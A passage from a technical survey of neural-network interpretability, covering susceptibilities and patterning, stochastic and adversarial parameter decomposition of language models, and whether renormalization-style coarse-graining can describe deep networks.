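where V is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, the improvement is about 11 per cent of V. This assumes that one knows which features are barcodes. If one ranks directions by variance instead, an informative feature with less than about 1.3 times the variance of a barcode feature becomes mixed up with the barcodes, and deleting the lowest modes removes useful information too. When few labels are wrong, it is best to delete nothing.

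### Modes of response

Baker and colleagues rank pairings between patterns in the data and parts of the network. They first randomly sample parameter settings near the trained one, as in estimates of the LLC. For a component such as an attention head, φ is the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary. The average of φ over the samples is the component's posterior expectation, ⟨φ⟩.

Now suppose that a small fraction h of the data is replaced by other data, such as computer code. Different settings then have low loss, so the average changes. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this change:

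χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The derivative is taken at h = 0, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The product nβ sets how strongly the sampling is weighted toward low loss. The covariance uses only draws made with the original data, so no retraining is needed.

The two expressions are equal because the new data multiply the probability of each draw by a factor proportional to exp(−nβhΔL). Suppose there are two equally likely draws, one with φ = 0 and ΔL = −1 and the other with φ = 2 and ΔL = 1. The average of φ is 1, and the covariance of φ and ΔL is 1. If nβ = 1 and h = 0.1, the draws' relative weights become 1.105 and 0.905, and the average of φ falls to 0.90. It therefore changes by −0.1 for a shift of 0.1, a rate of −1.

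Baker and colleagues calculated every head's susceptibility to many single tokens in context, treating each token as the new data. These numbers form the response matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each head. Its singular vectors come in pairs, one describing a pattern of tokens and the other a pattern of heads that responds to it.

In a two-layer transformer with three million parameters, the leading mode accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. All heads contributed to it about equally, and it mainly distinguished the beginnings of words from their endings. The next mode accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but in four independently trained models it separated the heads of the induction circuit, which work together to continue repeated sequences, from the rest. A third, still smaller mode partly matched the heads that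 close brackets. Ranking modes by variance therefore puts what the heads have in common first and the specialised mechanisms the researchers were looking for much lower.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) removed this common response and grouped the remaining responses into clusters. They found 510 clusters when they applied the method to 780,000 tokens in context and a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for italics, while "will", "must" and "should" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. About half of the clusters matched features found in a larger Pythia model by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active parts.

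The clusters stayed intact in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search of those models found only 241 to 358 clusters, possibly because sampling is harder in larger models. Unlike modes, the clusters have no order of importance.

### Working backwards from response to data

Wang and Murfet use the response matrix in reverse, which they call patterning. If dh lists small changes to the data and dμ the resulting changes in the posterior expectations, then dμ = χ dh, with χ now standing for the whole matrix. To produce a desired dμ, they calculate

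dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest suitable change. It divides the part of the target that lies along each mode by that mode's singular value. A low-ranked mode therefore takes a large change in the data to move.

They tested this on the induction circuit by changing how much the tokens at one end of its mode counted in training. When these tokens did not count at all, induction heads hardly formed. When they counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed earlier, and there were often three instead of one or two. The first result is not very surprising, because excluding these tokens removes the training signal for many of the tokens that induction predicts.

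In an experiment with two bracket rules, Wang and Murfet added sequences chosen to raise the LLC of the nesting rule, and all 100 retrained models learned to count brackets instead. Sequences chosen to raise the LLC of the counting rule pushed models towards nesting, but not in the intended way, because the LLC fell for both rules and fell further for nesting. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear formula.

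In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with nine billion parameters. Reward models score answers to train other models, and they tend to favour long, heavily formatted ones. The researchers measured how each training example would affect the loss on easy, normal and hard test questions, where "hard" means that the wrong answer has the more impressive style. They then reweighted the examples and trained again. As intended, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on hard questions and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on easy ones. However, they used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure these scores, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. The same example weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without any new measurements, so they seem to reflect the data as well as the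 particular network.

A susceptibility describes an average over sampled parameter settings, whereas a real network continues training from one setting. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the framework does not test whether the response would be reproducible if training continued. The retraining experiments help answer this for a few chosen changes, but not for the hundreds of clusters.

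### When the rankings agree

SVD and the curvature basis rank modes in the same order if the singular vectors of W match the eigenvectors of A and G and larger singular values correspond to higher curvature. Training tends to move W toward meeting these conditions. Each step adds multiples of gaᵀ to W, so the weights grow most along input and output directions that many examples share.

Staats and colleagues measured the input half of this match. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the singular vectors with the largest and smallest singular values had overlaps above 0.5 with eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. For unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the best match would typically be about 0.12. In one of Pythia's attention output matrices, whose singular values still looked like those of a random matrix, there was no significant overlap. These overlaps don't show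 that the matching vectors have similar ranks, and the strong match for the smallest singular values suggests that they often do not. Merullo and colleagues suggest that alignment explains why their SVD edit worked so well, but they did not test this directly.

Whether susceptibilities agree with curvature depends partly on the sampler. Suppose the loss is an exact parabola, and take a direction with average curvature h whose curvature on the new data is higher by b. Working out the covariance for that direction gives a contribution of

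−½hb / (nβh + γ)²,

where γ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. If the pull is weak, the contribution is proportional to b/h, the relative change in curvature. If the pull is strong, it is proportional to hb, which favours stiff directions as the curvature basis does.

When the data for the two-input layer shift towards the memorised example, that example's weight of 3 comes last in the curvature ranking but contributes about 1,000 times as much as the ordinary weight of 1 if the pull is weak. If the pull is strong, it contributes only about 60 per cent as much.

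## Which parts of its parameters does a network use on a given input?

A network uses different weights on different inputs, but singular values and average curvature give each piece of the weights a single rank for the whole dataset. A weight that matters slightly on every input can have the same average curvature as one that matters a lot on one input in a thousand, like the weight that stores the memorised example in the two-input layer.

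Calculating a separate Fisher matrix for each input does not solve the problem. With ten classes, the matrix for one image has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so nearly every direction is free on that image, and the few that aren't free can differ from image to image. A million images could give millions of unrelated directions. We want a single set of pieces for all inputs and a way to tell which of them each input needs, and parameter decomposition tries to learn both.

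*Interpretability in Parameter Space* illustrates the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over several layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space. On inputs where the network uses the fact, changing its parameters along this vector changes the output. On all other inputs, removing the vector completely should have no effect.

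A decomposition writes the network's parameters as a sum of such vectors, called parameter components. In its current form, it has four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's original parameters.
- Each input needs as few components as possible.
- On each input, one can remove the components it does not need, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

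The condition about combinations rules out components that only act as a lookup table. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every training input, chosen so that it reproduces the network's output on that input by itself, and then adds one leftover component to make the total correct. Each input needs only one component, but the components don't explain how the network works. They fail the removal test because keeping some of the other inputs' components alongside the right one would usually ruin the output.

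### The first two methods

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. It starts with many vectors, each with one entry for every parameter in the network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each vector influences the output, keeps the k most influential and runs the network with only those. Training adjusts the vectors so that this reduced network gives the original output. Other penalties make the vectors add up to the original parameters and keep the matrices they form low in rank. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has units.

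*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. It uses too much memory, because every component is as large as the network. For a model with 67 million parameters, 10,000 components would take 670 billion numbers. APD also works only for a narrow range of settings, and the user must choose k without knowing how many components an input needs. Finally, gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

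Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the replacement for attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights has 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it can be described with 3,840 numbers. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict how much of each subcomponent can be removed on a given input without changing the output. These predictions replace APD's gradients and its choice of k. Training tests them by removing random amounts of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones where APD failed.

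SPD's decompositions of language models could withstand random removals of subcomponents, but a deliberate search found removals that made the predictions worse than random guessing. Some subcomponents also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

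### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

A subcomponent reads its input along v and writes its output along u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, because networks can implement more computations than they have dimensions. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum exactly to the matrix.

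Every subcomponent c gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that one can remove it freely. To test this, VPD multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays intact. If g is 0, any fraction of it may remain. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so nothing the network needs should be left in it.

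A separate transformer predicts each part's importance from the activations that enter all the decomposed matrices. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. It only predicts which parts the network needs, and removing parts tests those predictions.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises |
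|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging removals that a search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals |
| Importance | High importances, so that each position needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are needed very often |
| Remainder | A large Δ |

Both reconstruction losses use the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The importance loss sums g^p over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the loss easy to minimise at first and closer to a count of the nonzero g values later.

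The frequency loss is meant to separate unrelated computations. Two rank-one pieces that share a reading or writing direction add up to another rank-one piece, and the importance loss does not favour splitting them. For a subcomponent needed n times in a batch, the frequency loss is n log₂(1 + n). It is therefore lower for two subcomponents needed 250 times each (about 3,990 in total) than for one needed 500 times (about 4,480).

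### Why random removals are not enough

Suppose 1,000 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input. Half of them add 0.01 to the output and the other half subtract 0.01, so their total effect is zero.

| What remains of the 1,000 subcomponents | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0 |
| None of them | 0 |
| A random fraction of each | Typically about 0.09 |
| Only the 500 that add to the output | 5 |

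Random removals change the output by more than 0.5 only about once in 20 million draws, so this decomposition passes the random test. But someone who removed the 500 negative subcomponents, thinking the network did not use them on this input, would change the output by 5. That squared error is 3,000 times the average for random removals. The ratio is 3n for n subcomponents that cancel in this way, so random draws reveal the problem when n is 2 but miss it when n is in the thousands.

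VPD finds the damaging combination by gradient ascent. It calculates how the error changes with each fraction r, shifts all the fractions in the directions that increase the error, and repeats. In the example, once the change in the output is slightly positive, every step keeps more of the positive subcomponents and less of the negative ones.

An unlimited search would be too strict. Networks that pack many computations into few dimensions have a little interference from computations they are not using. This noise normally cancels out, but a search could remove the negative noise and keep all the positive. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to reject a decomposition for this reason.

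A flaw differs from harmless noise in that the same removals do damage on many inputs. If the 1,000 signs in the example were shuffled at random for each new input, a pattern of removals tuned to one input would typically change the output on another by only about 0.16. VPD therefore keeps the search from tuning removals to a single text. The same pattern has to work on a whole batch of texts during evaluation. During training, it carries over from one batch to the next and is updated three times on each.

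### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a general collection of text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the embedding or unembedding. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use. The network needed an average of 205 at each position in the text, or fewer than nine per matrix. Those 205 contain fewer than 800,000 numbers in total.

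The decomposed model predicts text less well than the original. The last column below gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the decomposed model's loss.

| What the model runs with | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random removals | 2.84 | 27% |
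| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is substantial, because the original model reached 2.94 after only 12 per cent of its training. Much of what it learned later is lost, either because it depends on parts that the decomposition marks as unneeded or because of small errors in the parts that remain.

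Deliberate searches do far more damage than random removals. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The same removals had to work on 128 texts at once, so noise specific to one text can hardly explain the damage. The decomposition therefore meets the removal requirement only for random removals and fairly short searches. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but do not know how much a good decomposition should have.

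They also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace an MLP block with a wider network that has few active units. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active pieces. This was partly because VPD was trained on the model's final output and the transcoders on the output of each layer. When both were trained on the final output, the best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for.

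The transcoders were much more sensitive to a change in those conditions. Some were trained on clean activations from the original model, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The clean-input versions increased the loss by as little as 0.18 in the setting they were trained in, but by about 3 in the other. VPD increased the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each block does.

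Larger transcoders split their units into narrower ones, so the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. VPD, by contrast, used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half as many available as in the main run or four times as many.

### Attention across several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a head's boundaries need not match those of a computation. VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all the heads in a layer together. If the query subcomponents are uᵢvᵢᵀ and the key subcomponents are pⱼqⱼᵀ, the score between positions with activations x and y is

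s = Σ (vᵢ·x)(uᵢ·pⱼ)(qⱼ·y),

where the sum is over all pairs and the middle factor uses only the part of u and p that belongs to the head in question. (This leaves out the effect of position.) Each pair's contribution to the score can therefore be studied separately.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in most of the six heads. The network needs the query subcomponent on 97 per cent of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8 per cent. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The same query subcomponent, paired with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation and line breaks, also directs attention to phrase boundaries. A more specialised group of subcomponents, mainly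 in two heads, links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there".

### Tracing a prediction and editing one

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions. After the text "<u, v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. When they removed everything not needed to reproduce this prediction, 14 subcomponents remained. But this set failed completely when a search could restore parts of the removed subcomponents. A set chosen to withstand such a search had 162 subcomponents, even for the simpler case of predicting ">" straight after "u".

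The effect of removing subcomponents from a set also depends on how one tests the set. Removing certain attention subcomponents in the second layer reduced the real model's probability for ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. The researchers then removed the same subcomponents from the set chosen to withstand a search. The probability stayed at almost 1 when the model ran on that set alone, but fell to 0.021, much as in the real model, when a search could bring back parts of the other subcomponents. The researchers say in a post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that results like this cast doubt on the small subnetworks found with other methods.

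To test whether they understood a subcomponent, the researchers edited one by hand. It responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples caused fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. An adapter trained on ten examples caused fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it, so the result does not show how well hand edits work in general.

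### Decomposing only the relevant part

Many questions concern only one kind of input, and decomposing a whole model to answer them is wasteful. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a version of VPD that decomposes only the parts of the parameters that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs.

The method trains on both the chosen inputs and ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, the search can remove the remainder Δ, so the subcomponents must reproduce the network's behaviour without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully in place and incurs no penalty. Training therefore moves everything the chosen inputs do not use into Δ. The ordinary text is essential because the chosen inputs produce only a narrow range of activations, and without other text nothing determines how the subcomponents behave outside that range.

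After checking the method on toy models and two short prompts, Vigouroux and Sharkey used it to find everything in the four-layer model that processes CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition and returned 1,638 subcomponents. A model built from these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on all other languages tested, including English and Python.

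A later experiment used a 12-layer model that had memorised two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and completes both correctly. The method found 248 subcomponents involved in these completions, some specific to one line and others shared. Removing the specific ones erased the completions, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. A decomposition trained only on the two prompts also reproduced the completions, but removing its subcomponents badly disrupted the model's predictions on other text.

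In a stricter test, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents and adjusted their strengths. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little effect on other text. Training had never rewarded the subcomponents for being swappable, so this is better evidence that they store the associations. However, these associations are unusually easy to isolate because each is a short fixed phrase. If a network stores something in several redundant places, the method may find only some of them and leave the rest in Δ.

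### Does VPD work on larger models?

In a May 2026 post, the developers of VPD called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). Four months later, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) that VPD worked poorly on larger models. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three language models and compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

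One of their tests checks whether a component responds to a coherent kind of text. A language model is given five passages, four that activate the component and one that activates a different component, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Another test removes components chosen to affect a particular feature of the activations, and measures how far the effect is confined to that feature, compared with removing the same number of random components. A value of 1 is no better than chance.

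| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd passage found, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd passage found, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of edits, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Cao and colleagues argue that the model's final output gives too weak a signal for training components deep in a large network. ASPD instead trains the components of each matrix to reproduce that matrix's output. It also learns a set of features that describe the activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, and switches each component on when its feature is present. Adding the local training signal to VPD improved its score on the odd-passage test only slightly, so this signal cannot be the whole explanation.

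The comparison may understate what VPD can do. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the weight of the importance loss often needs tuning for each model, but Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three. They also trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion for the four-layer model's decomposition. Their importance networks were smaller too, although each had only one matrix to cover. However, Cao and colleagues report that VPD still did poorly when they adjusted the importance loss automatically. Nobody has yet published a successful VPD decomposition of a multi-billion-parameter model.

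ASPD shows which computations a matrix performs on an input, but not which of them the network needs for its output. It counts a component as active when its feature is present, whether or not later layers use the result. It drops the requirement that components add up to the weights, and it does not train them to withstand removal in arbitrary combinations, because adding losses for these properties had mixed or harmful effects.

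Components found by decomposing a network's weights can affect how it behaves. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and examined a known circuit that predicts which of two names comes next. Removing one query component and one key component from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name.

### Are the components real mechanisms?

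If a network had a single correct set of components, repeated runs of VPD should find it. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the four-layer model with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. The runs therefore agree much more than expected by chance but are far from identical. Transcoders trained separately for each layer reached 0.81.

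The developers suggest that many different decompositions may be equally valid, which is plausible because the requirements do not guarantee a unique answer. But poor training could also explain the disagreement, especially since it isn't safe to assume that any of the runs fully met the requirements. Targeted decompositions of the numpy and pandas prompts agreed better, especially in their reading directions. Of the 77 subcomponents found for both prompts together in the four-layer model, 69 closely matched ones found for a single prompt.

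The most convincing evidence comes from edits whose results the researchers predicted, such as exchanging "np" and "pd". These edits support treating the subcomponents involved as mechanisms, but they provide little evidence about the thousands that nobody has edited. Agreement between runs would not show whether those are mechanisms either, because two runs can produce the same error.

### Grouping subcomponents

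A mechanism can involve several matrices, while each subcomponent belongs to only one. To find larger components, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be needed at the same positions. They look for the grouping with the shortest description, measured by

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + αrᵢ).

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is needed, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group is needed whenever any of its members is. log₂ k is the number of bits it takes to name a group, and α is the weight given to each subcomponent one has to examine. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, mostly choosing those that reduce the objective the most.

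For two subcomponents that are needed equally often, merging reduces the cost if

α < (log₂ k / 2) · c/(1 − c),

where c is the share of one's positions at which the other is needed too. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, they merge if c is above about 60 per cent. With α = 60, it has to be above about 90 per cent. The size of the groups therefore depends on α, which the researchers did not tune carefully, and nothing in the method identifies a natural level of detail.

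One group combines subcomponents from the second and third layers that respond to opening angle brackets. The method misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as the queries and keys of an induction head, because it counts only subcomponents needed at the same position. Grouping after training also makes the removal test stricter than necessary. Subcomponents of the same component only have to be removable together, but VPD has already trained them to be removable separately.

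Bushnaq and colleagues also propose giving every subcomponent a cut-off instead of a nearly binary importance. Raising the threshold would then produce shorter and less accurate descriptions of the same computation, which resembles coarse-graining. So far, these descriptions list only the parts that matter and how strongly they influence one another. Calculating the output still requires running the original network's layers with the selected weights.

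## What would count as coarse-graining a deep network?

A coarse description of a network has to do more than list the parts that matter. It has to predict the chosen observables by itself, without the detail it leaves out. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes coarse-graining as a map from many variables to fewer,

(x₁, …, x_N) → (X₁, …, X_N′), with N′ < N,

along with a measure of the error this causes and a tolerance for that error. In a magnet, for example, a majority vote can replace each block of four spins with a single spin.

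This definition is easy to satisfy. For example, deleting a third of a language model's weights would qualify if its perplexity stayed within the tolerance. The renormalization group (RG) requires more, because the coarse variables must follow their own model, which can then be coarse-grained again. Doing this for a network requires a scale, a notion of which parts are close together, a rule for removing detail, a rescaling, observables to preserve and an error budget.

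### The six requirements

A scale orders variables from fine to coarse, as length does in a magnet. A network has several possible scales, and none is the obvious choice.

In a typical magnet, spins interact mainly with their neighbours, so averaging over a block of nearby spins removes details that hardly affect distant ones. Hidden units have no such neighbours, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, constructed a distance for a network with 500 of them. They calculated how strongly each pair interacts in the loss, then arranged the units along a line with strongly interacting ones near each other. The closest 2.5 per cent of pairs interacted only 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest 2.5 per cent, whereas in the simplest magnets, spins that are not neighbours do not interact at all. A random arrangement of the same units showed no decline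 with distance, but that is a weak comparison because even random interactions would show some decline if sorted this way.

Researchers who study other networks, such as trade between countries, have the same difficulty. In *Network Renormalization*, Gabrielli, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2024) explain that the RG traditionally relies on uniformity, symmetry, geometry and locality, and that real networks are far from uniform. *Geometry-free renormalization of directed networks* (2024) lists some substitutes for distance, such as merging nodes in a way that preserves the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of links, or grouping them by how a diffusing substance would spread between them. *Multiscale network renormalization* (2020) introduces a scheme that works for any hierarchy of groups. These methods preserve the pattern of links, but a neural network's output also depends on the exact weights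 and on the nonlinear functions between layers, so merging units could preserve the pattern and still ruin the output.

Physicists remove detail by averaging over the fine variables, using the probabilities that the model gives to their values. The choice of coarse-graining rule matters even in physics. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eliminating some of the spins in a two-dimensional magnet one by one. The result is exact but contains long-range interactions, and removing these by hand makes the predictions inexact. A further problem for a trained network is that it has only one set of weights, and therefore no probabilities to average with. Chen and colleagues used 30 separate training runs as their distribution. One could also sample weights near the trained ones, as in estimates of the local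 learning coefficient, but this distribution need not match the one over training runs.

The choice of rescaling determines which directions count as relevant. In the random walk, recording every n-th position and dividing distances by √n keeps the width of the jumps fixed and makes the drift relevant. Dividing by n instead would multiply the μ-th parameter by n^(1 − μ), making the drift marginal and the width irrelevant. Dividing by √n suits questions about fluctuations, while dividing by n suits questions about average motion. In physics, rescaling amounts to changing the units of measurement, but every quantity in a network is a pure number. Greenspan and colleagues write that the principles for rescaling a network are "currently unknown". The weights are little help in choosing a rescaling, because each rectified unit can be rescaled separately without changing the network's function.

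When physicists coarse-grain a system, they usually want to preserve its behaviour over long distances, and their theory often predicts how the error shrinks as the distance grows. For a network, the analyst has to choose which observables to preserve and how much error to accept. The observables might be next-token predictions, the results of a safety test or some property of the activations.

### Candidate scales

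Greenspan and colleagues discuss several possible scales, one of which uses a kernel, a table of similarities between inputs. In the neural tangent kernel, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters. This similarity measures how much a training step on one input would change the output on the other.

| Scale | Fine end | Coarse end | What it puts in order |
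|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Early layers | Late layers | Activations |
| Kernel eigenvalue | Small | Large | Patterns across inputs |
| Fisher eigenvalue | Small | Large | Parameter directions |
| Context length | Neighbouring tokens | Whole documents | Features of text |
| Noise level | Little noise | Much noise | Features of images |

The clearest case is the noise level in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Adding noise to a picture hides the textures first and the overall composition last, so each noise level corresponds to a level of detail.

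The Fisher eigenvalue is the scale that applies most directly to parameters. With n examples, the data determine the parameters along a direction with eigenvalue λ to within about 1/√(nλ). If λ is 0.0001, the uncertainty is about 0.1 with a million examples and about 1 with 10,000. With less data, the sloppy directions, which have small eigenvalues, therefore become poorly determined first. Greenspan and colleagues describe a scheme called Bayesian renormalization that discards the directions the data cannot resolve. The scheme doesn't require a distance between weights, but whether an uncertainty of 1 is large still depends on the units of the parameters.

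Different scales can rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose a linear model predicts a number at each token by adding two features. The grammar feature is randomly 1 or −1 at each token, while the topic feature stays at either 0.1 or −0.1 throughout a document. The kernel's eigenvalues are the average squares of the two features, 1 for grammar and 0.01 for topic, so a cut-off based on eigenvalues removes the topic feature first. The Fisher matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so it gives the same ranking.

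If we now use context length as the scale and average the predictions over many tokens, the grammar feature largely cancels out, but the topic feature does not.

| Tokens averaged | Squared error from dropping grammar | Squared error from dropping topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Beyond 100 tokens, grammar is the feature to drop. Both rankings are correct, but for different observables. Greenspan and colleagues suspect that if a network has a single natural scale, that scale combines several of these candidates.

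### The scale-aware programme

Greenspan and colleagues propose a research programme called scale-aware interpretability. Several of them work at Principles of Intelligence, which has since set up a division for this kind of research. According to *Introducing PIRAMID*, the division's three teams work on learning theory, interpretability tools, and models of data.

The programme distinguishes implicit from explicit renormalization. Implicit renormalization is coarse-graining that the network carries out during training or while processing an input. A language model, for example, tracks the topic and the speaker over long passages as well as the grammar of the current sentence. Explicit renormalization is coarse-graining that an analyst applies afterwards. The analyst might delete weights with low curvature, using the share of curvature kept as the scale, or change the size of a sparse autoencoder.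 A small autoencoder may have a single feature for scientists, which splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one.

An analyst can choose any cut-off, but the resulting description may have little to do with how the network works. Greenspan and colleagues therefore want the finest level of an explicit description to match the finest structure the network has learned. Finding that level is largely an empirical problem.

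They also define relevance relative to a scale, so a feature can be relevant to one observable and irrelevant to another. In their glossary, a network feature is relevant if perturbing it significantly changes the chosen observables. This is closer to stiffness than to relevance in physics, because the effect does not have to grow under coarse-graining. They expect that coarse-graining a network indefinitely would leave only noise, so they stop at the scale where the observables are measured.

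### The guarantee

The property they most want to establish is separation of scales. Given a coarse description, changes confined to the irrelevant directions should not be able to alter an observable by more than a fixed amount. For parameters, we can write this as

|X(θ + d) − X(θ)| ≤ ε for every d in S with ‖d‖ ≤ r,

where X is the observable, S is the set of irrelevant directions, r is the largest change allowed and ε is the error budget.

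The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows why r is necessary. A small step along its zero-eigenvalue direction hardly changes the output, but a large one can reduce it to zero. The same step also changes the output ten times as much for x = 10 as for x = 1, so the guarantee has to specify the inputs as well as the step size.

"For every d" is the hardest part to establish, because testing random changes shows only what typically happens. The parameter decomposition of a four-layer language model held up fairly well under random removals, but a deliberate search found combinations of removals that ruined the model's predictions. Greenspan and colleagues consider a strict bound on all irrelevant components ideal and a probabilistic guarantee reasonably achievable. They hope to derive the probabilistic guarantee from hierarchical conditional independence, which means that once the coarse variables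 are known, the fine detail in one region should give almost no information about distant regions. In a magnet, for example, once the average spin of a block is known, the exact arrangement of its spins should add little information about spins far away.

A parameter that shrinks under coarse-graining may not be safe to remove. Physicists call such a parameter dangerously irrelevant if large-scale behaviour still depends on it. Suppose a quantity m settles where the energy −m² + um⁴ is lowest, at m² = 1/(2u). If u is 0.01, m is about 7, and if u is 0.0001, m is about 71. The smaller u becomes, the more it affects m, and if u is zero, the energy has no lowest point.

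The paper proposes this guarantee but does not prove it for any network. Greenspan and colleagues plan to start with toy models trained on artificial data whose hierarchy is known, and then build a general tool for real networks. They expect some guarantees to weaken outside idealised cases.

### Compressing states and compressing parameters

Coarse-graining can remove either a system's states, such as a magnet's spins or a network's activations, or its parameters. In the magnet that Machta and colleagues studied, hiding some of the spins also made most parameter directions sloppy. In some simple networks, however, one kind of compression occurs without the other.

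A network that adds up 1,000 independent inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, compresses 1,000 numbers into one. But if every input has a variance of 1, the Fisher matrix is the identity, so all 1,000 weights matter equally. The two-weight network, by contrast, compresses no states, because one can recover its input from its output, but only the product of its two weights matters.

Rajpal and Goodman define a separate Fisher matrix for each kind of compression. One measures how the network's next representation responds to its current activations. The other measures how the representation responds to the network's fixed settings, after allowing for the way training compensates for them. Their experiment used related information-based measures instead of computing either matrix, and found that the two kinds of compression appeared at different times. The parameter measure was halfway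 through its rise by about epoch 8, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The activation measure first fell, then reached the halfway point of its later rise at about epoch 40. Evidence that a network has simplified its activations is therefore not evidence that it depends on fewer parameter combinations.

### Keeping what predicts distant parts

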